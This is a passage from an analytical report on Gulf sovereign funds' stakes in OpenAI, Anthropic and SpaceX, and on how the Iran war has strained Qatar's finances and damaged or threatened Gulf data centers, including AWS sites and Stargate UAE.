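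The foundation's control also has practical limits. In November 2023 the nonprofit's board used its legal power to fire Sam Altman, but took him back within days after nearly all the staff threatened to leave. A company that regularly needs new capital may find it similarly hard to ignore its investors, whatever their voting rights.

### The request not to fund rivals

According to Financial Times and Wall Street Journal reports summarized by Arabian Business, OpenAI asked its investors during the October 2024 round not to fund five other companies: Anthropic, Elon Musk's xAI, Safe Superintelligence (founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist), the AI search company Perplexity, and Glean, which makes search tools for businesses.

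MGX later invested in two of them. It took part in xAI's $20 billion round in January 2026, before xAI merged with Musk's rocket company SpaceX. In February it co-led a $30 billion round at Anthropic. OpenAI still accepted MGX as a co-leader of its own round in March, so MGX faced no visible penalty for backing Anthropic. In May, MGX joined another Anthropic round, of $65 billion.

OpenAI's request did not keep MGX from investing in competing companies. The request may never have been binding, since the reports don't mention a contract, or OpenAI may have stopped insisting on it as it needed more money.

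MGX's stakes in three rival companies give OpenAI a good reason to limit what it tells MGX. They also make MGX unlikely to champion OpenAI in particular, because if customers move from ChatGPT to Anthropic's Claude, MGX loses on one investment and gains on another.

### The argument over Gulf money in AI

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told staff in a 2025 memo that the company would seek investment from the UAE and Qatar, and acknowledged that this would enrich "dictators". He had previously argued that democracies should set the terms on which powerful AI enters the world, partly so that they would not be overpowered. Anthropic had also turned down Saudi money, according to a CNBC report cited by The American Bazaar.

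The Decoder's *Anthropic’s CEO admits compromising with authoritarian regimes to secure AI funding* reported that Amodei was "not thrilled" about this but thought it impractical to run a business on the principle that "no bad person should ever benefit from our success". According to Invezz, the memo's practical argument was that staying at the frontier of AI was becoming harder without such capital. Futurism's *So Much for Ethical AI* treated the memo as a reversal by a company that had long presented itself as the ethical one.

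The moral objection applies equally to OpenAI. The UAE is a federation of hereditary monarchies that bans political parties, and its rulers get richer when MGX's shares rise in value. Refusing their money would prevent that only until OpenAI's IPO, after which any government could buy the shares on the stock exchange, as Gulf funds already do with other technology companies. A private company can still refuse a closer relationship that includes early access to shares and the status of a co-leader.

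MGX's chairman is also the UAE's national security adviser, so critics can reasonably ask whether he will treat a stake in a leading AI company purely as an investment. But shares alone don't give their owner access to OpenAI's models or the chips they run on. The data centers in Abu Dhabi are a more serious security concern, because the hardware would be on Emirati soil.

The American government seems fairly relaxed about this. It loosened its limits on AI chips for the UAE after the country's support in the Iran war, according to a headline in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East. But that is weak evidence that the arrangement is safe, because a reward for wartime support has little to do with how well anyone guards the chips.

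MGX also has unusually close links to the circle around President Trump. Trump announced Stargate at the start of his second term, with MGX as one of its funders. MGX invested $2 billion in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in 2025. That May, a co-founder of World Liberty Financial, a crypto company linked to the Trump family, announced that MGX would pay for the stake with World Liberty's dollar-pegged stablecoin. In January 2026, MGX was named as a shareholder in the venture that kept TikTok running in the United States.

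The worry is that a foreign state that needs American permission to import chips was sending business to the president's family. This doesn't prove that MGX received a favor in return, and OpenAI had no part in the Binance deal. But a future American government might treat MGX, and possibly the companies that took its money, less favorably as a result.

OpenAI could probably manage without MGX. MGX supplied at most $9 billion, about 7% of the March round, or 10% excluding the $35 billion that Amazon has to pay only if OpenAI goes public or reaches a technological milestone. The Next Web reports that MGX plans to spend up to $10 billion a year on all its investments and that OpenAI spent about $34 billion in 2025. MGX's entire annual budget would therefore have covered less than four months of OpenAI's spending.

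MGX has no vote on OpenAI's board, but it has bought into every major funding round since October 2024. If it skipped the next one, other investors would want to know why, which gives it some influence.

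## Which other Gulf funds are exposed to OpenAI, and which have backed its rivals?

MGX is the only Gulf state investor known to own OpenAI shares directly. Mubadala has an indirect interest because it co-founded MGX. OpenAI also discussed an investment with Saudi Arabia in 2025, with no known result. The other big Gulf funds are not known to own any of the company, and several have backed its competitors, mainly Anthropic and Elon Musk's SpaceX, which merged with the AI company xAI in February 2026. So although OpenAI's revenue is good evidence of demand for AI, it is a poor guide to how most of the region's AI shares are doing.

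### Who holds OpenAI shares

| Investor | Exposure to OpenAI | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| MGX (Abu Dhabi) | Documented direct holder | Official statements about its purchases |
| Mubadala (Abu Dhabi) | Indirect holder | Founding partner of MGX |
| Abu Dhabi Investment Authority (ADIA) | No holding found | Absent from OpenAI's list of investors |
| L'imad Holding (Abu Dhabi) | No holding found | Absent from the list |
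| Public Investment Fund (PIF, Saudi Arabia) | Reported in talks | Report of June 2025 on talks with Saudi Arabia |
| Humain (the PIF's AI company) | No holding found | Absent from the list; invested in xAI |
| Qatar Investment Authority (QIA) | No holding found | Absent from the list; invested in Anthropic and xAI |
| Kuwait Investment Authority (KIA) | No holding found | Absent from the list |
| Hussain Sajwani (private investor, Dubai) | Reported holder, direct or indirect | Press report without size or route |

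OpenAI named 28 investors when it announced its March 2026 round, and MGX was the only one from the Middle East. But the list is incomplete. OpenAI introduced most of the names with "including" and left out the individuals who invested through banks.

A company's list of investors can be incomplete. Anthropic named 18 "significant investors" in its $65 billion round of May 2026, including MGX but not Qatar's QIA. But QIA (2026) announced that it had taken part, for the third round in a row. "No holding found" therefore doesn't rule out a stake that neither the fund nor the company has announced, or shares bought from employees.

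eWEEK's *OpenAI Pursues $50B Investment From Middle East* (2026) reports that Mubadala put $12.9 billion into AI and digital assets in 2025 and that the PIF committed $36.2 billion to AI initiatives, but neither total is evidence that any of the money went to OpenAI. The PIF's figure may also cover more than AI, since eWEEK uses the same figure to rank the fund as the world's largest dealmaker.

Meetings have also been a poor guide to which funds will invest. In January 2026 Sam Altman was in the UAE negotiating with the region's sovereign funds about a round that could reach $50 billion, but MGX was the only one of them on OpenAI's list of investors in March. On the autumn talks, 智通财经's *传OpenAI洽谈阿联酋资本参与300亿美元融资* (2026) reported in October that several Emirati funds might invest together, but named only MGX. Mubadala, ADIA or L'imad could be among the others.

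The PIF is in the "talks" class because Muppidi reported in June 2025 that OpenAI had discussed raising money from Saudi Arabia, and the PIF would be the obvious source. Nine months later it was not among the investors OpenAI named, so the talks probably led to no investment, or only a small one.

The only private investor in the table is Hussain Sajwani, founder of the Dubai property group DAMAC. According to Gulf News' *How a late-night call made Sajwani $3b on Anthropic*, he holds stakes in OpenAI, SpaceX and Anthropic, and expects billions of dollars in returns across the three. The article doesn't give the size of his OpenAI stake or explain how he bought it.

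### How a fund can profit without owning the shares

Mubadala is exposed to OpenAI through its stake in MGX, which owns OpenAI shares. Its indirect interest equals its share of MGX multiplied by MGX's share of OpenAI, but neither percentage is public. If Mubadala owned 40% of MGX, for example, and MGX owned 2% of OpenAI, Mubadala's interest would be 0.8%, or $6.8 billion at the $852 billion valuation that still applied in August. G42, MGX's other founding partner, is exposed in the same way. Mubadala also backs G42, which gives it a second, smaller indirect interest in OpenAI.

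Other governments may also have gained stakes in OpenAI through MGX's $49 billion fund. Dina (2026), in *MGX AI fund hits $50bn as Abu Dhabi courts outsiders*, reports that MGX was already spending the money on OpenAI and xAI, along with chips and data centers. If that is right, the regional sovereign funds that invested in it indirectly own a very small stake in OpenAI. An investor who supplied $1 billion would own about 2% of the fund's holdings, so if the fund held 1% of OpenAI, that investor's share would be worth around $170 million before fees.

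Venture capital funds work in much the same way. A Gulf fund promises money to a venture firm, the firm buys shares in OpenAI and other startups, and the Gulf fund eventually receives its part of the proceeds, minus the firm's fees and share of the profit. Sajwani, for example, owns about a quarter of his Anthropic holding through a fund run by Lightspeed Venture Partners, according to a Forbes estimate in the Gulf News article.

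Gulf funds probably often invest in OpenAI indirectly, through venture funds. Weber, Sriram and colleagues (2026) write in *War in the Middle East & Rising Interest Rates Threaten the Funding* that the major venture firms have long counted on Middle Eastern money. They cite an estimate by Jack Selby, who runs the investor Peter Thiel's family office, that this money makes up 25% of the capital invested in AI worldwide, though they place this at the high end of such estimates. OpenAI's March list of investors includes many venture firms, among them Sequoia Capital, Thrive Capital and Andreessen Horowitz. At least one Gulf fund very likely has money in the funds that bought the shares. But venture firms rarely disclose who invested in which fund, so no amount can be assigned to Qatar or Kuwait.

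Funds can also gain exposure to OpenAI through listed companies, whose shares anyone can buy. Microsoft owned roughly 23% of OpenAI after the March round, so a fund with 0.5% of Microsoft would have indirectly held a little over 0.1% of OpenAI, worth about $1 billion. ADIA and KIA presumably own some Microsoft shares, as almost every large global investor does. But most of Microsoft's value comes from its other businesses, so good news from OpenAI would do little to raise its share price. Nvidia's link to OpenAI is even weaker. It invested $30 billion in March for about 3.5% of the company, and it gains more from selling chips, which it can do whichever AI company wins.

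The PIF and Mubadala made sizable investments in SoftBank's first Vision Fund, launched in 2017 (Hancock, 2026, *The Gulf states are betting big on AI*), but those investments give them no claim on SoftBank's stake in OpenAI, which was about 11% at the end of 2025. SoftBank bought its OpenAI shares through a later vehicle, Vision Fund 2, which it financed largely with its own money. To profit from that stake, a Gulf fund would have to own shares in SoftBank Group itself, which trade in Tokyo. A 1% holding in SoftBank would amount to an indirect stake of about 0.11% in OpenAI, subject to the claims of SoftBank's lenders, who are paid first.

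### Gulf money in Anthropic

Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. It sold its shares at $83 each, valuing the company at $1.5 trillion, according to AP's *Anthropic reportedly prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026). The shares closed the day 17% above that price, even though American share indexes had fallen to seven-month lows (Stan, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, 2026).

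An MGX spokesperson told Bloomberg that the firm's stake in Anthropic showed a paper gain of about $20 billion at the closing price of $97.17. MGX already owned Anthropic shares when it co-led the February round at a valuation of $380 billion. It bought more in May at $965 billion and again in the IPO, according to Varghese in *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain*. 界面's *Anthropic创纪录IPO助阿布扎比AI投资机构MGX浮盈200亿美元* (2026) notes that the gain would make MGX one of Anthropic's largest institutional shareholders, excluding founders and strategic investors.

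The gain also implies that MGX owned at least 1.1% of Anthropic. A holding must be worth more than the gain on it, so MGX's was worth over $20 billion, and the whole company was worth about $1.76 trillion at that price. The true figure may be around 1.5%. Shares from the February round had roughly quadrupled in price by the first day's close, after allowing for dilution. If MGX had bought its whole stake in that round, it would have paid about $6.7 billion for shares now worth $27 billion.

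The same calculation isn't possible for MGX's OpenAI stake, because MGX hasn't published a gain on it. Varghese describes the March round as MGX's fifth follow-on investment in OpenAI, which suggests one or two purchases beyond the four already known, unless that count treats installments as separate investments. For the OpenAI stake to be worth $20 billion, MGX would need to own 2.3% of the company at the August valuation, or 1.6% at the $1.25 trillion valuation OpenAI sought in the autumn. Either is possible, but there is evidence of a gain this large only for the Anthropic investment.

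MGX's gain is still only on paper. Anthropic's shares fell 9% the next day, which would have cut the value of MGX's holding by at least $1.8 billion. Early shareholders also usually have to wait months after an IPO to sell.

The Qatar Investment Authority (QIA) invested in Anthropic in September 2025. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Stake Propels Qatar’s $524 Billion Fund Deeper Into AI* (2025) reported that Anthropic called QIA a "significant" investor in a $13 billion round that valued the company at $183 billion. QIA invested again in February and May 2026, but its statement on the May round gives no amounts.

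Anthropic shares bought at the valuation of the first purchase were worth more than seven times as much at the close on 19 November, after allowing for dilution. OpenAI shares from the October 2025 staff sale had only about doubled by the time the company sought funding at a $1.25 trillion valuation. For a Gulf fund investing in the autumn of 2025, choosing between the two companies mattered far more than deciding to invest in AI at all.

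Sajwani did even better through DAMAC, which paid $50 million in 2024 for Anthropic shares that a court was auctioning from the estate of FTX, a bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange. Anthropic was then worth $18 billion. He has bought more shares in every round since and now values the whole stake at about $3 billion. Forbes estimates $1.9 billion, based on a holding of around 0.1%. At Anthropic's first-day closing price, a $3 billion stake would be about 0.17% of the company. DAMAC has not published its percentage.

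### Gulf money in xAI and SpaceX

Saudi and Kuwaiti money has gone mainly to Musk's companies. Humain invested $3 billion in xAI's $20 billion round in early 2026, shortly before xAI merged with SpaceX, and its stake converted into SpaceX shares. QIA, the Oman Investment Authority and Kingdom Holding, the company of the Saudi prince Alwaleed bin Talal, invested in xAI in December 2024. Two Abu Dhabi companies, International Holding Company and Alpha Dhabi, bought shares in SpaceX in 2022.

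| Investor | Anthropic | xAI or SpaceX |
|---|---|---|
| MGX | At least 1.1%; paper gain of about $20 billion | Part of xAI's $20 billion round, amount undisclosed |
| PIF and Humain | None found | $3 billion through Humain; the PIF reportedly ordered $1–5 billion of SpaceX's IPO |
| QIA | Three rounds, amounts undisclosed | xAI round of December 2024, amount undisclosed |
| KIA | None found | Reportedly ordered $1–5 billion of SpaceX's IPO |
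| Oman Investment Authority | None found | xAI round of December 2024, amount undisclosed |
| Prince Alwaleed and Kingdom Holding | None found | 0.63% of SpaceX |
| International Holding Company, Alpha Dhabi | None found | SpaceX since 2022, amounts undisclosed |
| Hussain Sajwani | About 0.1%, by Forbes's estimate | SpaceX stake, size undisclosed |

SpaceX went public in June 2026. It planned to sell 555.6 million shares at $135 each, for a total of $75 billion, and CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* confirms that it raised that much. That price valued the company at about $1.77 trillion.

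Prince Alwaleed is the only Gulf shareholder in SpaceX whose stake has a published value. Just before the listing, *SpaceX IPO means more to the Gulf than you might expect* (Hancock, 2026) put his 0.63% at around $10.6 billion. That is slightly less than 0.63% of $1.77 trillion, probably because the percentage dates from before SpaceX issued the new shares. The sovereign funds probably also made large paper gains, but their size is unknown because the stakes were too small for SpaceX to have to report them. Humain's gain depends on the rate at which its xAI shares converted to SpaceX shares.

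The PIF and KIA each reportedly ordered between $1 billion and $5 billion of shares in the listing, according to The Daily Circuit's *JP Morgan pours $20B into Gulf + SpaceX gets sovereign billions* (2026). Investors often receive fewer shares than they order in a popular IPO, so the actual purchases may have been smaller. A fund that paid $135 for a share worth $135 had not yet made a profit, so only shares bought earlier could bring a windfall on the day of the listing.

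### Is OpenAI's revenue a useful indicator for these funds?

The Middle East item of 17 August presented OpenAI's results as an indicator for regional investors, and MGX, at least, follows them. Varghese reports that at an October review, MGX's directors noted strong revenue growth at both OpenAI and Anthropic. They also discussed SpaceX's growing revenue from leasing out computing capacity, which depends on AI companies having customers of their own.

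The same logic applies to data centers in the Gulf. Humain wants to raise a $2.5 billion fund to help pay for 250 megawatts of capacity in Saudi Arabia, and hopes to list its own shares by 2029, according to *Saudi's Humain is planning an IPO and a $2.5 billion fund* (Hancock, 2026). Investors are more likely to back both plans if people are paying for AI. The revenue of OpenAI, one of the two largest sellers of AI, is direct evidence that they are.

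Annualized revenue grew by almost 40% at both OpenAI and Anthropic in the summer of 2026. Anthropic's rose from $47 billion in May to more than $65 billion by mid-August, and OpenAI's rose from about $29 billion at the end of June to more than $40 billion. OpenAI was therefore not simply taking revenue from Anthropic, and Qatar's investment in Anthropic was also doing well.

By the autumn, OpenAI's revenue was no longer a useful guide to how Gulf investors in Anthropic were doing. OpenAI's annualized revenue was flat while Anthropic completed the largest IPO in history and MGX reported its $20 billion gain.

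There are also signs that OpenAI and Anthropic take growth from each other. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a reading of the company's IPO filing, Mowshowitz (2026) wrote that Anthropic's growth slowed in the third quarter as OpenAI's surged, and was likely picking up again in the fourth as OpenAI stalled. Two quarters are weak evidence, and a company of Anthropic's size would probably have slowed anyway. But some switching is to be expected, because the two sell very similar products to the same businesses.

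If customers moved $5 billion of annual spending from Anthropic to OpenAI, and investors valued a dollar of revenue equally at both, a fund that owns part of both companies would gain only if it owned a larger percentage of OpenAI than of Anthropic. QIA would lose, unless it has an undisclosed OpenAI stake. MGX, OpenAI's most prominent Gulf shareholder, might also lose, because it owns at least 1.1% of Anthropic and its share of OpenAI could be anything up to about 4%. It would lose if its OpenAI stake were 0.69%, the figure on the anonymous cap-table website.

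The figure matters less for Kuwait and Saudi Arabia because much of SpaceX's value comes from rockets and satellite internet, which have little to do with how many people pay for ChatGPT.

Anthropic has also become the bigger of the two companies by revenue. Its latest published annualized revenue was above $65 billion in August, while OpenAI's was about $50 billion three months later. Anthropic's figure is gross and OpenAI's is net, but this can't explain the whole gap. Even if Anthropic made all its sales through cloud partners, which keep about 16%, it would keep about $55 billion. Anthropic also had a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026, Mowshowitz notes, while OpenAI was losing money.

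Anthropic was worth $1.5 trillion at its IPO price and about $1.76 trillion at the first close, while OpenAI sought a valuation of $1.25 trillion from private investors. OpenAI has put off its own listing until at least 2027, according to 智通财经. In August, the Gulf funds had to rely on anonymous reports about both companies. Since November, MGX and QIA have been able to check Anthropic's share price on any trading day. That price is a much better indicator of how their AI investments are doing than OpenAI's revenue is.

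## What has the Iran war cost the Gulf funds and their data centers?

The war has done the most visible damage to Qatar's public finances. In the third quarter of 2026, the government collected about $9 billion less from oil and gas than a year earlier and ran a deficit of more than $6 billion. Saudi Arabia and the UAE, which can export some of their oil without using the Strait of Hormuz, have kept investing in AI. Amazon's data centers suffered the worst known damage, and some customers' data in Bahrain and the UAE is permanently lost. Iran has also threatened Stargate UAE, the Abu Dhabi project that G42 is building with OpenAI. Emirati planners are redesigning the campus in response to the threat, but nobody has published the cost.

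### How a blocked strait reaches a fund

A Gulf sovereign fund gets most of its new money from the state's oil and gas surplus. When tankers can't leave the Gulf, export income falls, but the government still has to pay wages and keep hospitals open, so the budget goes into deficit. The government can then cut spending, borrow or take money out of the fund. Even if it only borrows, the fund receives no new money and has to pay for new investments from its own income or by selling assets.

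Qatar depends on liquefied natural gas (LNG), gas cooled to a liquid so that ships can carry it. Before the war, Qatar supplied about a fifth of the world's LNG, and all of its LNG exports have to leave through the Strait of Hormuz. Those exports fell from around 20 million tons a quarter in 2025 to less than 2 million in the second quarter of 2026, according to Bloomberg figures that Hancock cites. After a strike on one of its tankers near the strait in July, Qatar largely stopped sending ships.

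Qatar ran a deficit of QAR21.2 billion ($5.8 billion) in the second quarter, then its widest since 2016, according to *Iran war blows hole in Qatar budget* (Sergie, 2026). The deficit grew to QAR22.8 billion ($6.3 billion) in the third quarter, with revenue of QAR17.1 billion and spending of QAR39.9 billion, according to finance ministry figures in The Peninsula's *State budget posts QR22.8 billion deficit in Q3 2026* (2026).

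Oil and gas brought in only QAR10.7 billion of that revenue, 75.2% less than a year earlier, according to Haberler's *Katar bütçesi Hürmüz kriziyle ilk 9 ayda 54,3 milyar riyal açık verdi* (2026), a Turkish report. They must therefore have brought in about QAR43 billion in the third quarter of 2025. Without that drop of about QAR33 billion, Qatar would have had a surplus of nearly QAR10 billion instead of a deficit.

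Spending cuts alone could not have closed the deficit. The state spent QAR16.9 billion on wages, almost as much as its entire revenue. It spent QAR6.9 billion on major capital projects, so canceling all of them would have covered less than a third of the deficit.

For the QIA, Qatar's sovereign fund, these sums are unpleasant but manageable. Qatar's deficit for the first nine months was QAR54.3 billion, or about $15 billion. Covering all of it would have taken less than 3% of the QIA, which Bloomberg valued at $524 billion in 2025. At the third quarter's pace, the deficit would reach $25 billion a year, or almost 5% of the fund, which is roughly what a large, diversified fund might hope to earn in an ordinary year. The war has probably stopped the QIA from growing, but deficits of this size would take many years to exhaust it. Qatar has not published how much it has borrowed or how much,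 if anything, it has taken from the fund.

A fund that has to supply cash also can't sell everything it owns at short notice. The QIA's Anthropic shares were unlisted until November, and the fund may not be free to sell them yet. It could more easily sell listed shares and bonds and turn down new private deals. A cash shortage at home can therefore slow a fund's AI investments even when those investments are doing well.

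### Why higher prices help some exporters more than others

A war that blocks oil shipments also raises the price of the oil that still gets out, so export income falls less than volume does. A country that exports half as much oil keeps 75% of its income if the price rises by half, and all of it if the price doubles.

Weber and colleagues wrote that Middle Eastern governments' oil exports were down by half or more in September 2026, and that higher prices had made up for part of the loss. In August, Prime (ПРАЙМ) put the world's oil shortage for the third quarter at 1.8 million barrels a day, more than twice earlier forecasts. A shortage that large benefits any exporter that can still get oil to its customers.

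Saudi Arabia has a pipeline to the Red Sea, and the UAE has one to Fujairah, a port on the Gulf of Oman outside the Strait of Hormuz. Neither pipeline fully replaces the strait, but both countries can still sell some oil at the higher price. Qatar has no such route for its gas. European gas prices reached €75 per megawatt-hour in early September, more than double the level a year before, but selling a tenth of the usual volume at twice the usual price brings in only a fifth of the usual income.

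| Country | Route around Hormuz | Signs of financial strain | AI investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qatar | None for LNG | Deficit of about $15 billion in nine months | Reportedly pulled back |
| Saudi Arabia | Pipeline to the Red Sea | Cuts to large non-tech projects; new foreign borrowing | $15 billion of planned technology deals |
| UAE | Pipeline to Fujairah | Fewer air passengers; less trade with Iran | MGX still buying; Abu Dhabi campus under redesign |

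The UAE has lost income outside oil too. Hancock (2026) reported in *Saudi fires up Gulf AI race with $15 billion tech deals* that Dubai's airport handled 31.3% fewer passengers in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier, and that 16 missiles had hit its infrastructure since February. The number of airlines flying there fell from about 90 before the war to 56 in early September. In August the UAE said it would cut trade ties with Iran. That trade was worth $21 billion in the ten months before the war, according to Iranian figures. Dubai, which has little oil, bears much of this cost, while MGX and the largest sovereign funds belong to Abu Dhabi.

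Although some business left, assets under management in Abu Dhabi's financial center, ADGM, were 54% higher in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier, Hancock reported. The government can't spend that money because it belongs to investors, but the increase suggests that they still regarded the emirate as a reasonable place to run a fund.

### Which funds have cut back on AI?

In mid-September Weber and colleagues judged that only Qatar had pulled back, while the UAE and Saudi Arabia were "charging ahead". They gave no figures for Qatar's pullback. The QIA had joined Anthropic's funding round in May, three months into the war, so any pullback must have been partial or come later. The judgement fits the budget figures, but it is not evidence that Qatar sold any AI shares.

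The main evidence that Saudi Arabia remains ambitious is the $15 billion of technology deals it announced at LEAP, a conference the war had delayed by four months. Together AI, an American cloud company, agreed to build a 250-megawatt data center with Humain, the PIF's AI company. Amazon plans up to 50 megawatts there by 2028. xAI announced its first data center outside the United States, starting at 50 megawatts and eventually growing to 500.

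The $15 billion is planned spending, not money the PIF has already spent, and foreign partners will presumably pay for part of it. The plans show that foreign companies still want to build in Saudi Arabia, which is arguably more useful to the kingdom than another promise from its own fund.

The PIF is restraining spending at the companies it owns and scaling back its giant construction projects, but it has kept AI in its budget. Weber and colleagues also mention cuts to the LIV golf tour. The war is only part of the cause. The PIF's budget was already getting tighter in August 2025, when it wrote down the value of its giant projects by $8 billion, six months before the first strikes.

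Saudi Arabia can still borrow. In early September it sold $3.25 billion of sukuk, bonds structured to comply with Islamic law, in its first foreign debt sale of the war. Investors ordered about $16.5 billion. Saudi companies have had a harder time selling shares. The contractor Mutlaq Al Ghowairi postponed a listing that could have raised up to $800 million, a bad sign for Humain's plan to go public.

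Abu Dhabi had enough cash for acquisitions at home. In August, its state fund L'imad offered to buy out the minority shareholders of Abu Dhabi Ports at a price that valued the whole company at $8.66 billion. Prime (ПРАЙМ) explained that full ownership would let the government make decisions faster while the war disrupted shipping. L'imad would pay less than $8.66 billion because it has to buy only the shares that others own, and the same applies to its other target, TAQA, valued at $81 billion. Still, a government short of money would be unlikely to buy more of its port operator while the war was disrupting shipping.

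By December little had changed in this ranking. In November MGX bought Anthropic shares in the IPO and increased its stake in OpenAI. Qatar's quarterly deficit was no longer growing quickly but had not shrunk. One of the country's LNG tankers passed through Hormuz on 8 September, the first visible transit since July. But in late October Hancock (2026) noted in *Global AI leaders gather in Dubai as the emirate expands its ambitions* that QatarEnergy, the state gas company, was turning to the United States for LNG. This suggests that it still could not ship its own gas freely.

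### What is Stargate UAE?

The American and Emirati presidents launched the project in Abu Dhabi in May 2025. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) described a 5-gigawatt campus, the largest of its kind outside the United States, with G42 leading the consortium. Stargate UAE is the first gigawatt of that campus. G42's partners in it are OpenAI, Oracle, the chipmaker Nvidia, the network equipment maker Cisco and SoftBank. G42's data center company Khazna is constructing the buildings.

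Data centers are measured in power because electricity limits how many chips they can run. At full size, the campus's electricity use could equal up to a quarter of the UAE's current demand, according to *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026). At that rate, Stargate UAE alone would account for about 5%, and its first 200 megawatts for about 1%.

Sources disagree about what the commonly cited price of $30 billion covers. Hancock applied it to the entire campus in June, but *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, applies it only to the first gigawatt. Reuters is more likely to be right, because $30 billion for the whole 5-gigawatt campus would be $6 billion per gigawatt, too little to pay for the chips alone. At the Reuters price, the first 200 megawatts would cost about $6 billion and the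 full campus about $150 billion.

Nvidia's first chips for the campus reached the UAE in May 2026. Under the loosened American export rules, some companies, including G42, can buy advanced chips without seeking US approval for each purchase. The UAE had agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in Stargate's data centers in the United States in return for access to American technology. More than 100 Chinese technology companies exhibited at Dubai's AI festival in October. Exhibiting at a trade fair doesn't breach a chip agreement, but a less friendly US administration could object to it.

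OpenAI's commitment is the least clear part. In 2025 it presented Stargate UAE as the first foreign site of its infrastructure program. It has since scaled back other foreign Stargate sites and dropped the name from newer projects, according to *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026), a Bloomberg report published in Arabic by the Saudi daily الاقتصادية. The Abu Dhabi campus has reportedly dropped the name for its first phase too. In September OpenAI said it was making good progress in the UAE, shortly before the press reported that it had paused leasing there. The lease terms aren't public, so it is unclear how much of the planned gigawatt the pause affects.

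OpenAI is still doing business in Abu Dhabi. *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment* (Lee, 2026) reported that the company signed agreements there at the start of November on energy, investment and the use of AI in government. Those agreements could bring OpenAI customers and capital, whereas a lease would commit it to years of payments. Because OpenAI is losing money, it has obvious reasons to prefer the agreements.

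Construction continued through the war. In early September Khazna still planned to start up the first 200 megawatts in the fourth quarter and said it had seen no drop in customers' demand or confidence, though a developer in the middle of a project would be unlikely to report one. EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (2026) repeated the 2026 target on 26 October. By early December, with less than a month left to meet that target, there was no public sign that the site had opened.

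### The strikes on Amazon

In early March, Iranian drones directly hit two Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centers in the UAE, and another drone landed close enough to damage a third in Bahrain. AWS, Amazon's cloud division, reported structural damage, power failures, and water damage from putting out fires, according to Fortune (2026). Iran's Revolutionary Guard claimed responsibility and said it had attacked Amazon for supporting the American military.

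AWS had designed its system to survive the loss of a building. It divides each region into availability zones, which are groups of data centers far enough apart that a fire or power cut in one should not affect the others. This design protected against independent accidents but not a coordinated attack. The strikes disabled two of the UAE region's three zones at once, as TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* explains, so customers who had copied their data to a second zone could lose both copies.

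Service in Bahrain got worse over the following weeks, and in April the loss of a second zone took the whole AWS region offline. At the end of that month, AWS stopped charging customers in Bahrain and the UAE and expected repairs to take several months, according to TRT World's *Amazon says its cloud regions in Bahrain, UAE suffered damage*. In July, satellite images showed damage to two Amazon data centers in Bahrain after Iran said it had fired missiles at them.

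AWS concluded on 15 September that it cannot recover any data that customers stored only in the Bahrain region or only in one of the three UAE zones. Markovic (2026), in *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain*, reported that work continued on the other two UAE zones and that Bahrain's customers would have to wait until early 2027 for further news. AWS said in a statement quoted by Haranas (2026), in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*, that most customers had already moved elsewhere, using backups or data they could still reach.

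Amazon can afford the damage, since AWS had revenue of $42.2 billion in the second quarter and Amazon plans to spend $220 billion on infrastructure and equipment in 2026. The Gulf states didn't own the damaged buildings, so their sovereign funds took no direct loss on them. But for years the states had offered foreign technology companies cheap power and plenty of land in a safe place, and they have lost the claim to safety. A bank in Dubai that has spent six months running its systems from another continent may be slow to move them back.

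Amazon's new plans in Saudi Arabia suggest the damage to the region's reputation has limits. Microsoft also said it would open its Saudi data center region to customers in November.

### What will protection and delay cost?

In April, Iran named Stargate UAE as a possible target. Its armed forces released a video with the caption "Nothing stays hidden from our sight" and a map purportedly showing the site. Two people familiar with the project told Reuters that the complex is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and has come under attack. Being near the base probably gives the complex better air defense but also exposes it to more missile fire.

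Emirati officials began to rethink the campus soon after the war started. They had planned a single site of 26 square kilometers. According to Reuters' sources, they will now probably spread most of the later phases across the country, with some facilities underground. The most sensitive data, such as the military's, may be stored inside mountains in the north. Sources also described interceptors for drones and missiles, jamming equipment, blast-resistant concrete, and extra backup power and cooling. The first phase should go ahead at the original site with some added protection. G42 said work was progressing as planned.

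Amazon's experience suggests that spreading data centers out helps less than it might seem, since its UAE data centers were already in three zones. Using several sites forces an attacker to use more weapons and limits the damage from a single hit, but each site needs its own power connection and probably its own air defenses.

Reuters could not determine what the changes would cost or how long they would take. Weber and colleagues expect hardened data centers to at least be more expensive. If protection added a hypothetical 10% to the price of Stargate UAE, it would cost $3 billion. Some of the real cost may not appear in the project's accounts, because the armed forces would probably pay for the interceptors.

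Insurance is another expense without a published figure. Ordinary property policies usually exclude war damage, so an owner has to buy separate cover or accept the risk. After the strikes on Amazon, an insurer would presumably charge much more for a site that Iran has singled out on video. If private cover became too expensive, the Emirati government could guarantee the buildings itself. It would pay nothing unless they were damaged, but could then owe billions.

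The Together AI deal allows a rough estimate of the cost of delay. Its 250 megawatts should bring in more than $5 billion of annualized revenue in the first year, or $20 million per megawatt. At that rate, the first 200 megawatts in Abu Dhabi would earn $4 billion a year, and each month of delay would cost about $330 million in sales. The true loss would be smaller, because the forecast came with a deal announcement and an idle data center uses little electricity. Still, a nine-month delay could cost as much in lost sales as the 10% for protection.

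A bigger danger for Abu Dhabi than a 10% overrun is that foreign tenants don't come and state-financed buildings stand empty. Winston Ma, a New York University professor and AI investor, told Bloomberg that Gulf funds can build data centers and supply power, but that without long-term commitments from Western cloud companies the projects could end up as high-tech real estate without servers. Local investors were undeterred, but an adviser at FTI Capital Advisors said some international investors were waiting while others carried on almost as before.

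### When the shares and the buildings part ways

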